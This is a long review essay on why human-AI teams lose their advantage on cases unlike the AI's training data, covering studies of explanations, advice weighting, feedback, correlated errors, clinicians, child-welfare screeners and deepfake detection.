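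The researchers created the shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same mark to images that the model had placed in other classes. If the model moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class, they counted it as defective. They counted a model as sound if it moved fewer than 10%, whichever mark they used.

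One type of explanation colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. It can reveal that the model depends on a hospital tag, but only if the user looks at an image with a tag on it. This is a serious limitation for shifted cases, because images from a new hospital may lack the tag. The shortcut no longer works on those images, but the colouring will cover ordinary parts of the picture.

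Adebayo and colleagues also compared the colouring for defective and sound models on hand X-rays without a tag. They used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. One of the four colouring methods scored 0.75, so its pictures for the two models looked much alike. The other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their pictures did differ. But a hospital normally has only one model, so its staff would have no picture from a sound model to compare with. The methods also tended to colour the tag when a model did not rely on it, which could lead users to reject a sound model. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

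The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). Only some participants knew about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
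|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Coloured image parts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People did not reject the defective model when they hadn't been told about the cues, whichever explanation they saw. When they had been told, only those shown the importance of named concepts rejected it. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so it can test only for cues that someone has already thought of.

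The ratings are slightly more encouraging than the paper's conclusion. Among people who had no warning, two kinds of explanation lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's median stayed at 4. These people may have sensed a problem without being sure of it. But a one-point difference is weak evidence on this scale. People who knew about the cues and saw only predictions rated the defective model a point higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

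This study measured whether people would recommend a model, not whether they would override it on a particular case. A person could reject a classifier and still miss its individual errors, or recommend it and correct most of them. Researchers could study overrides by giving people the defective model's advice on new images, some with the cue on the wrong class and some without the cue.

### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

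The debugging exercise in *To Err Is AI!* was based on the idea that practice might teach people what to look for in an explanation. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with ten influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight practice reviews in which they corrected the highlights, said whether the advice was right, and got feedback after each review. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or the feedback.

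After the exercise, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They followed good advice less often and got no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

The choice of practice reviews may have contributed to the decline. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each main set, but on only four of the eight practice reviews. The researchers wanted to show its strengths and weaknesses equally, which made it look less reliable than it was. Participants already underestimated the AI before the exercise, estimating that it would get about 6 in 10 right. The exercise also may not have caused the decline, because the changes between the two main sets did not differ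 significantly across the four groups, including the control group.

The paper gives poor performance on out-of-distribution data as a reason for the exercise, but the experiment did not test shifted cases. The researchers drew the reviews in the main sets from the evaluation and test parts of the dataset that also supplied the AI's training data. The exercise therefore failed on cases like the training data. It might help people more on shifted cases, where greater caution does less harm because the AI's advice is wrong more often. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an additional set of reviews from another source, such as restaurant reviews, and reporting the results for each set separately.

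### Examples instead of highlights

Explanations that show similar training cases are more promising for revealing a shift, because they include information about the data itself. If the closest matches to a 19-year-old defendant are all 25 or older, a judge can see the gap. Chen and colleagues compared example-based explanations with ones that highlight features, in a study of 26 people who reasoned aloud while making predictions from tables and texts. Each example-based explanation gave two similar training cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for both.

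With feature-based explanations, people did no better than without the AI and followed too much of its wrong advice. With examples, they followed less of the wrong advice, and the team was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. The researchers found three ways in which people came to override the AI:

- They had a strong view of the answer, and the AI's prediction contradicted it.
- They had a view of which features should matter, and the explanation showed the AI relying on the wrong ones.
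- They had a view of what AI systems are bad at, and concluded that this prediction was unreliable.

Noticing a shift falls mainly under the last of these. It requires people to doubt a prediction because of the kind of case it concerns, even if they have no better answer. Examples can prompt this doubt by showing that the AI got a similar case wrong or that the supposedly similar cases are not very similar. Highlights mostly help people who already have a firm view of which features should matter, and few people have one for an unfamiliar kind of case.

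The study is too small to be conclusive. Almost three quarters of the participants had used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts, so they probably knew more than most people about how an AI can fail. The researchers compared two kinds of explanation and two tasks, but they did not compare familiar cases with shifted ones. They cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than highlighted features to help people rely on an AI appropriately.

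The choice of test images also matters. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, presents image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Their explanations show up to five training images and mark the parts that match. On sketches, artworks and images altered to fool an AI, these classifiers were between 1.3 and 4.8 percentage points more accurate than a standard one. But the 709 people in the study saw only ordinary photographs of objects and birds from the same collections as the training images, so the study did not test whether the explanations help people notice a shift.

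People had to decide whether the AI's label was right, and the researchers chose the photographs so that half of the labels were wrong. On the bird photographs, people who saw matched parts did better than people who saw only a label and a confidence score. The first two rows of the table give the measured rates for the better of the two new classifiers. The other rows show how many labels people would judge correctly at those rates if the AI were right more or less often.

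| Per cent, bird photographs | Label and confidence only | With matched parts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 41.2 | 53.5 |
| Right labels accepted | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Labels judged correctly if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| Labels judged correctly if the AI is right 60% of the time | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| Labels judged correctly if the AI is right 85% of the time | 82.6 | 81.1 |

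People shown matched parts rejected more wrong labels, but also more right ones. This improved their accuracy in the experiment because half of the labels were wrong. If the AI were right 85% of the time, roughly the accuracy of these classifiers on the full set of bird photographs, the same behaviour would make people slightly less accurate. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 76%. The explanation could therefore help more on shifted images than on familiar ones, even if people did not notice the shift, because there would be more wrong labels to reject. This assumes that people would reject right and wrong labels at the same rates on shifted images as they did in the experiment, which nobody has tested.

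The two groups in the table used different classifiers and saw different images, which could account for part of the difference. People who used the same new classifier and saw the same kind of example images, but without the marked parts, are a closer comparison. They judged 65.7% of the labels correctly, 4 percentage points less than people who saw the marks. People who saw the training images most similar overall to the picture rejected only 33.2% of the wrong labels, fewer than people with no explanation. A simple similarity search finds images that look like the picture whether or not the label is right, which may make a wrong label more convincing. On the photographs of everyday objects, people with no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for the groups with examples.

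The improvement in team accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report comes from a different arrangement, in which the system automatically accepts the AI's most confident labels and people check only the rest. On everyday objects, team accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than the AI's own, whether people saw matched parts or no explanation. On birds, the gain was 0.8 points with matched parts and 0.1 points with no explanation. Most of the benefit on everyday objects therefore came from dividing the work by confidence. This division could do harm on shifted images, because the system would accept any confident but wrong label without a person seeing the image or its explanation.

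## How to find out why the team's advantage shrinks or reverses

Explanations are only one of the things that can fail on shifted cases. Some of the change in the team's advantage over the AI is arithmetic, since a team looks better next to an AI that has become less accurate, and some may arise because the cases are harder for people too. There are four other likely causes: people may not be skilled enough to know when to overrule the AI, they may give its advice the same weight on every case, they may have no feedback that would tell them to change that weight, or they may start making the same mistakes as the AI.

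### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

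| Team compared with | Experiments where people alone beat the AI | Experiments where the AI beat people alone |
|---|---|---|
| The better partner | +0.46 | −0.54 |
| People alone | about +0.46 | +0.74 |

In the left column, people are the better partner, so comparing the team with the person is the same as comparing it with the better partner. If a shift makes the AI less accurate than the person, the team moves from the right column to the left. It should then start to beat the better partner, while its gain over the person shrinks.

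This is a prediction, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not test whether team performance depended on the cases resembling the AI's training data. The ten possible influences they tested included the type of task, the type of AI and the presence of explanations.

Their suggested explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They illustrate it with an experiment in which the tasks differed but the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same.

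| Per cent correct | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain why one team scored 4 points below it and the other scored 17 points above it. To score 17 points above the AI, people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 bird photographs.

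The mechanism also gives a reason to doubt the prediction. A shift can make people more accurate than the AI just by making the AI worse, without improving their judgement. Suppose people override 9% of the AI's verdicts on hotel reviews, at random. The team will score about 69%, as it did in the experiment. Now suppose the reviews come from a new website, where the AI is right only 50% of the time and people alone still manage 55%. If people keep overriding at random, the team will score 50%, which is lower than the 55% they would score without the AI.

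The experiment by Liu and colleagues hardly tests the prediction. The AI was less accurate than unaided people on shifted cases only in the bail task, where the gap was 0.9 points and no team was significantly more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

To test whether relative skill is the cause, researchers could pick a set of familiar defendants in the bail task on which the AI is right 55% of the time and unaided people 56%, the same as on the shifted set. If teams do equally well on both sets, relative skill is enough to explain the original difference. If they do worse on the shifted set, something else about that set matters. Researchers could also change people's skill directly by having one group practice on young defendants without the AI. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, that group should get better at choosing which predictions to override.

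### One weight for every case

Even skilled people will do badly if they combine their judgement with the AI's in the same way every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit *naïve advice-weighting*. A person who has it takes an average of the two predictions:

final prediction = *w* × AI's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction

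and keeps *w* the same from case to case. The right *w* depends on how accurate each prediction is, so it should change when the AI becomes less reliable.

Suppose a person's own predictions are typically off by 20 units on every kind of case, while the AI's are off by 10 on familiar cases and 40 on shifted ones. Suppose also that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that both are too high as often as too low. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for different weights.

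| Weight on the AI | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 10.0 | 40.0 |

The best weight to give the AI is 0.8 on familiar cases and 0.2 on shifted ones. A person who uses 0.5 for both does worse than the AI on familiar cases and worse than working alone on shifted ones. No single weight avoids both losses, because beating the AI on familiar cases requires a weight between 0.6 and 1, while beating the unaided person on shifted cases requires one below 0.4. A person who learns to use 0.8 on familiar cases and keeps using it on shifted ones will typically be off by 32.2 units on the shifted cases, compared with 20 for someone who ignores the AI.

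Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. On some products, people had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They followed the algorithm too closely on those products and not closely enough on the others, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though the algorithm was otherwise a black box. In a third, the researchers steered people towards changing the algorithm's prediction only to account for information it lacked, instead of averaging it with their own. Error fell by 34%.

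These experiments varied the value of people's own information but not the reliability of the algorithm, so they are closer to Meehl's broken leg than to the 19-year-old defendant. The difference affects whether it helps to show people a list of the algorithm's features. In the broken-leg case, people could see from the list that the algorithm has no information about the plaster cast. The list for the bail aid would include age, so a judge would see no gap to correct for. *Warnings and Endorsements*, which the same three researchers co-wrote, provides more direct evidence, because its participants adjusted predictions too similarly for typical cases and outliers.

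A fixed weight can be hard to recognise in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a judge averages her own risk estimate with the aid's and detains anyone whose average is above 50%. The aid puts two defendants at 60%. She puts the first, a familiar kind of defendant, at 45%, so the average is 52.5% and she follows the aid. She puts the second, a 19-year-old, at 30%, so the average is 45% and she overrides it. An observer might conclude that she trusts the aid less for teenagers, but she gave its estimate half the weight both times. Researchers who suspect a fixed weight should ask for numerical estimates before and after the advice, and calculate the weight for each kind of case.

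People may use equal weights out of habit, or because they believe that the AI is equally reliable on both kinds of case, which would make equal weights sensible. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to control what people know about the AI's performance.

### No feedback on the new cases

People can learn how reliable an AI is from a stated accuracy figure or from watching it work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affect how much people trust a model, and that the effect of stated accuracy can depend on observed accuracy. Both come mostly from familiar cases, so they may be out of date once the cases shift away from the training data.

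People correct this impression slowly through experience. In the bail task, the AI was right on 68.4% of familiar cases and 55.0% of shifted ones. If one defendant in ten were under 25, and so a shifted case, its overall accuracy would be 67.1%, too close to 68.4% for anyone to notice the difference by watching. A judge who kept a separate tally for young defendants would need to learn the outcomes of about 100 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, and participants in the experiment judged only ten.

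People may also learn the outcome late or never. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

When people don't see outcomes, they look for other cues to a model's accuracy, and the experiments by Lu and Yin show how they can use its agreement with their own answers. In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether a participant in a speed-dating event wanted to see a date again, using 22 facts about the pair. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and answered again, without ever learning who was right. The first 20 tasks were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident. The majority in the pilot had been right on 14 of them and wrong on the other six.

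Lu and Yin made up the predictions of three models. Each model was right on 14 of the 20 tasks, but one agreed with the majority on all 20, one on 14 and one on only eight. Everybody then did ten more tasks on which people tended to be unsure, and saw the same predictions. People who had seen full agreement switched to the model's answer more often when it differed from their first answer than those who had seen little agreement, by about half a standard deviation. Reliance increased whether the model was right or wrong.

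The model that people relied on most could improve their accuracy the least. It was wrong on all six tasks that the majority got wrong, so combining its answers with the majority's could not raise the score above 14 out of 20. The model whose answers matched the majority's least often was right on those six tasks and wrong on six others, so either it or the majority was right on every one of the 20 tasks.

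After a shift, this habit therefore helps only people whose confident beliefs about the new cases are right. People who are unsure learn little when the aid disagrees with them, and may fall back on the trust they developed in it on familiar cases.

The last ten tasks in the experiment put people in a similar position, because they carried their view of the model from tasks they felt sure about to tasks they felt unsure about. But all the tasks came from the same set of speed dates, and no model had been trained on only some of them, so applying the result to cases unlike a model's training data is an inference.

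Telling people how accurate the AI has been can make matters worse when the cases change. In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. This figure then clearly affected how much they relied on the model, while their earlier agreement with it no longer had a detectable effect overall. That is an improvement if the next cases are like the previous ones. After a shift, a figure from familiar cases could lead people to dismiss their disagreements with the AI, which may be their only warning.

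Disagreement with the model is not a dependable warning, even without a figure. In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were on tasks where they agreed with the model and on tasks where they disagreed. Their main analysis covered 308 people, whose overall agreement with the model was similar across the groups. If people had agreed with the model on tasks they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other such tasks made them rely on it less. If they had agreed with it mostly on tasks they were unsure of, confident disagreement had no detectable effect.

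To test whether missing feedback is the cause, researchers could label every case as familiar or shifted for all participants, then tell one group the AI's overall accuracy and another its accuracy on each kind of case. Both groups need the labels because the separate figures would otherwise also reveal that there are two kinds of case. If the group with separate figures gives the AI less weight on shifted cases and makes smaller errors, the other group was missing information. If people know both figures and still give the AI the same weight on both kinds of case, habit is the better explanation.

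### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

A team can also lose its advantage because the partners' errors become more correlated, even if neither partner becomes less accurate. Suppose the person's and the AI's predictions are both typically off by 20 units, and the team uses the average of the two. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 14.1 units. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 19.0 units. Equal weights are still the best choice, but averaging now reduces the typical error by only 1 unit instead of 5.9.

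*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, by Yewon Byun and Bryan Wilder, gives a condition for how much overlap a careful forecaster can accept. She knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts move with hers, but not how well the AI's track the truth. In the basic version of the model, all errors follow a normal distribution. By adding a positive multiple of the AI's forecast to her own, she can be certain of improving on her own forecast only if

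γ < δ × Var(H | truth) / Var(H)

H is her own forecast, and the fraction is the share of its variance that is noise. δ is the lowest value she considers possible for the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and her own. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in her forecasts is noise, she can accept a γ of up to 0.2. On an unfamiliar topic, she has to allow for the AI being less informative, and if δ drops to 0.2, the limit on γ drops to 0.08. γ also rises, because if the AI's forecasts still move with hers but may track the truth less closely, more of what they share may be error. A perfectly rational person may then have no safe way to use an AI that would in fact have helped. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite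 directions, she only needs to be sure that δ is above some positive number, however small.

Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors mostly go in the same direction. On 181 ForecastBench questions, the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.96. Some correlation is unavoidable with yes-or-no events, since two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always make the same error. The correlation between human errors and GPT-5-mini's was 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments from a collection called TESS. They also tried prompts meant to make the AI err differently from people, such as an instruction to take the opposite view to typical forecasters. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset made the correlation negative.

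For their test on left-out topics, Byun and Wilder used the formula

prediction = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × AI forecast

They fitted it once to the other topics and once to half of the left-out topic, then tested both versions on the remaining half. The table shows the mean squared error for some of the 14 topics, with the TESS figures in thousandths.

| Left-out topic | Formula from other topics | Formula from the same topic | Change in slope |
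|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench: prediction markets | 0.170 | 0.137 | −0.11 |
| ForecastBench: data series | 0.152 | 0.182 | −0.02 |
| ForecastBench: prices | 0.178 | 0.343 | −0.95 |
| TESS: immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 | +0.34 |
| TESS: race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 | +0.40 |
| TESS: credibility in sexual misconduct cases | 20.46 | 13.28 | +0.28 |
| TESS: representation | 0.06 | 0.20 | +0.77 |

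The formula from other topics had higher error on nine of the 14 topics and lower error on five. Among the TESS topics, the largest increase was on sexual misconduct, but results there varied a lot between random splits of the data. The increases on immigration and race are more convincing, because the error was more than six times as high and varied between splits by much less than the increase. But TESS has only about four experiments per topic (43 across ten topics).

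The slope in the last column is Cov(H, A) / Var(A), where H is the human forecast and A is the AI's. A slope of 0.5 means that people's forecasts are on average 5 points higher where the AI's are 10 points higher. Researchers can calculate the slope before anyone knows the right answers, so a change in it could be an early warning that an old formula no longer fits.

The slope is not a reliable warning. Its two largest changes were on prices and representation, and the old formula did better than the new one on both. One reason may be that the slope only describes how the two forecasts move together, so it can be the same whether both track the truth or both make the same error.

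Error can also rise on a new topic when the overlap between human and AI errors hasn't changed. For example, people may overestimate every effect on that topic, which would make the combined formula less accurate whatever the AI did. To check for this, researchers could fit one formula to the human forecasts alone and another to the AI's alone on the old topics, then apply both to the new one. If these lose as much accuracy as the combined formula, the cause is probably not a change in how the two sets of errors are related.

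In all these tests, a regression combined the human and AI judgments, and nobody made a decision after seeing the AI's forecast. People may do worse than a regression because they can overlook the overlap between their own errors and the AI's. Radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two, according to a study by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the second mistake *correlation neglect* and include it in a theory of when AI help improves decisions and when it impairs them. A radiologist who makes this mistake treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even if both are reacting to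 the same misleading shadow. If errors overlap more on shifted cases, agreement is weaker evidence there, and people who neglect the correlation will not notice.

An experiment could test this by pairing people with two AIs that are equally accurate on the shifted cases, one that errs mostly where unaided people also err and one that errs elsewhere. Lu and Yin built their artificial models in much the same way. If the team does well with the second AI and badly with the first, overlap in errors matters apart from relative skill.

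### Which causes have evidence from shifted cases

The habit of using too constant a weight has the best direct support, which comes from the experiments with outliers in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Warnings reduced the problem by about a third, so the experiments don't show how much of it came from habit and how much from people not knowing which cases were outliers.

Byun and Wilder's results on held-out topics are also direct evidence that a formula for combining human and AI forecasts can fail on a new topic. They don't show that overlapping errors caused the failure or that people would be affected in the same way.

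Almost all the evidence on relative skill and missing feedback comes from experiments that did not separate shifted cases from familiar ones. Far more results support relative skill, but they compare tasks people are good at with tasks they are not, which differs from a shift that makes only the AI less accurate. Missing feedback is plausible because people cannot respond to a drop in accuracy without some sign of it, but it is unknown how much of the team's loss it explains on shifted cases.

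## How to check the result with working professionals and users of language models

Most people in the experiments so far were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for small payments, with advice from a simple classifier. Professionals know their work, often have information that the AI lacks, and can do real harm when they get a case wrong. Many now use general-purpose language models, and outsiders usually don't know what data those models were trained on. Any of these differences could change how well people handle cases unlike the AI's training data.

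Most of the studies of professionals discussed here test people on cases where the AI was wrong, whether or not the cases were unlike its training data. The two don't always coincide, since an AI can be wrong about an ordinary patient and right about an unusual one. Choosing only cases with wrong advice also largely determines the result in advance, because people using the AI cannot do worse than the AI alone, which scores zero, and will rarely do better than people working without it. These studies can still measure how much wrong advice lowers people's accuracy.

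### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

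| Clinicians' accuracy (%) | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0 | – |
| Standard model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The researchers built the error into the model instead of finding patients unlike its training data. But the error resembles one that a distribution shift can expose. A rule that links old age to pneumonia could work well on a ward where most of the very old patients have pneumonia, then fail on another ward.

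The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard one raised it. If an aid behaved like the standard model on familiar patients and like the biased one on shifted patients, clinicians without heatmaps would gain 2.9 points on the first group and lose 11.3 on the second. The aid would stop helping overall once about one patient in five was a shifted case, or about one in three with heatmaps.

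Heatmaps should have had a better chance of helping here than explanations had in the laboratory, because the biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, and clinicians know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. But heatmaps raised accuracy by only 2.3 points with the biased model (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2) and by 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to catch errors, the benefit should have been clearly larger with the biased model. The interval rules out a full recovery of the lost 11.3 points, but the heatmaps could have recovered more than half.

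Experts may gain little from this kind of explanation even when nobody has tampered with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, which was not a significant further gain. The review does not describe the scans as coming from outside the training population.

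A sharper test is to give clinicians a false explanation of an AI's advice. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the list of features and their contributions to an insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If clinicians follow the advice as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, they are probably not checking the reasoning and would be unlikely to notice when a shift makes it inappropriate.

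### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Clinicians who answer a survey know that no patient depends on their answers, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied decisions that affected real families. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide which calls the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

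A technical fault then gave the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero where the records held something else. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. These were not shifted cases either, since the families came from the county that supplied the training data. They are closer to Meehl's broken leg, because workers could look up the correct records and had also heard the call.

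Workers investigated 66% of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it mistakenly labelled mandatory. So they overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

They did better when the score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at nearly the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

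The workers' extra suspicion seems to have been justified. When the county investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, it offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and to 15% of the others. Both figures cover only families that workers chose to investigate, so they do not measure how many wrong decisions workers made about the rest.

These results are more encouraging than most of the laboratory evidence, but workers might have judged the wrongly labelled families to be at lower risk even without seeing a score, just as unaided participants in the bail task disagreed more with hidden predictions about young defendants. Calls from before August 2016 could have served as a comparison, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct which wrong scores the faulty system would have given those families. The tool did influence decisions overall.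 Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could consult the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse. The tool also gave no explanations. Showing workers its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led them to skip checking the records themselves.

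The direction of an error may matter to professionals but not to online workers. The same paper cites a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones. An experiment on shifted cases should therefore include errors in both directions, because people who simply dislike one kind of outcome may seem good at spotting mistakes.

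### Patients from another hospital

To test directly how clinicians perform on cases unlike the training data, researchers could have the same clinicians read cases from the hospital that supplied that data and from another hospital, some with the AI's advice and some without. None of the clinical experiments above compared hospitals in this way.

An older trial could serve as a starting point, because it included both right and wrong advice and an unaided group that judged the same cases. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read descriptions of 16 patients in January 2021. Half the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one for eight of the patients. The patients had common conditions such as asthma, pneumonia and heart failure, so the wrong lists don't show that those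 cases were unlike the AI's training data. Researchers could add unfamiliar cases by taking half the patients from a hospital that the AI had not learned from, but they would need far more than 11 physicians in each group.

They should also check whether the explanations remain equally good at the new hospital. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested a system that rates surgeons' skill. The researchers trained it on data from one institution and applied it at two others, a true shift from the training data. They compared how reliable its explanations were for surgeons who had operated on prostate glands of different sizes. The explanations scored 0.54 for one group and 0.47 for the other at the original institution, 0.63 for both at the second, and 0.58 and 0.63 at the third, where the order reversed. Staff who had learned at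 the first institution when to trust the explanations could therefore be wrong at the third. The comparison did not test how clinicians use the explanations.

### Faked videos

Deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated with AI, provide some of the clearest evidence on true shifts, because new methods of making them keep appearing and a detector can learn only from the methods in its training data.

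In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether videos were real. After giving a first answer, people saw a detector's estimate and could revise their answer. Fifty of the videos came from the held-out set of a competition that the detector had won. The researchers added a real and a fake video each of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The detector gave the fake Kim video a 2% chance of being fake and the fake Putin video an 8% chance. The researchers suggest that it failed because it had learned from videos with swapped faces, while these two had synthetic lip movements.

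| Per cent correct | People before advice | People after advice | Detector alone | Gain over the person | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 competition videos | 66 | 73 | 80 | +7 | −7 |
| Kim deepfake | 56 | 34 | 0 | −22 | +34 |
| Putin deepfake | 70 | 55 | 0 | −15 | +55 |

Both gains change sign on the shifted fakes. The advice made people much less accurate than they had been alone, but they were still far more accurate than the detector.

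According to the paper's abstract, participants who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. This is true of the crowd's averaged answers, but the average individual who saw the prediction was right on 73% of the competition videos, against the detector's 80%. The detector also did better on these 50 videos than on the competition's full held-out set, where it was right on 65%.

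People had good reasons to doubt the detector on the political videos. They could ask whether Putin would say such a thing, or say it in English. Yet at least 39% of the people who had correctly identified the Kim deepfake abandoned their answer, as did at least 21% of those who had correctly identified the Putin one.

Two fakes are too few to show how people treat shifted cases in general. The detector was also extremely confident about both, and people may have followed its confidence, as they might have on a familiar video. To separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the shift, researchers would need to compare familiar and shifted fakes on which the detector was equally confident and equally wrong.

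The real videos of the leaders could supply the missing cases, those in which the detector's advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses these data, reports that the detector was 78% accurate on all 54 videos, or 42 correct. It was right on 40 of the competition videos and wrong on both political fakes, so it must have been right on both real videos of the leaders. Someone who learned to dismiss its advice on political videos would have dismissed those two correct answers.

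Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, used many more cases unlike the training data but did not show people any AI advice. They compared 200 people and 95 detectors on a standard benchmark and on a new collection of home videos that volunteers recorded on their own devices, then combined the human and AI judgements by formula.

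| Per cent correct | Benchmark | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Average detector | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| People combined | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| Detectors combined | 86.9 | 60.7 |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1 | 92.4 |

The home videos differed from every detector's training data. The benchmark videos resembled the training data of only about a third of the detectors, because the researchers trained each design separately on three datasets and only one came from the benchmark. The table therefore probably understates how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from videos like its training data to home videos.

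Combining people and detectors achieved complementary performance on the benchmark, where the combination beat the combined people by 5.1 points. It did not on the home videos, although it still beat the combined detectors by 31.7 points. The formula gave people and detectors equal weight on both collections, even though the detectors were nearly useless on the home videos. This is the fixed-weight problem again, except that a formula set the weights instead of a person. The detectors still contributed something, because the combination made no highly confident errors on the home videos, while the combined people made them on 1.0% of videos.

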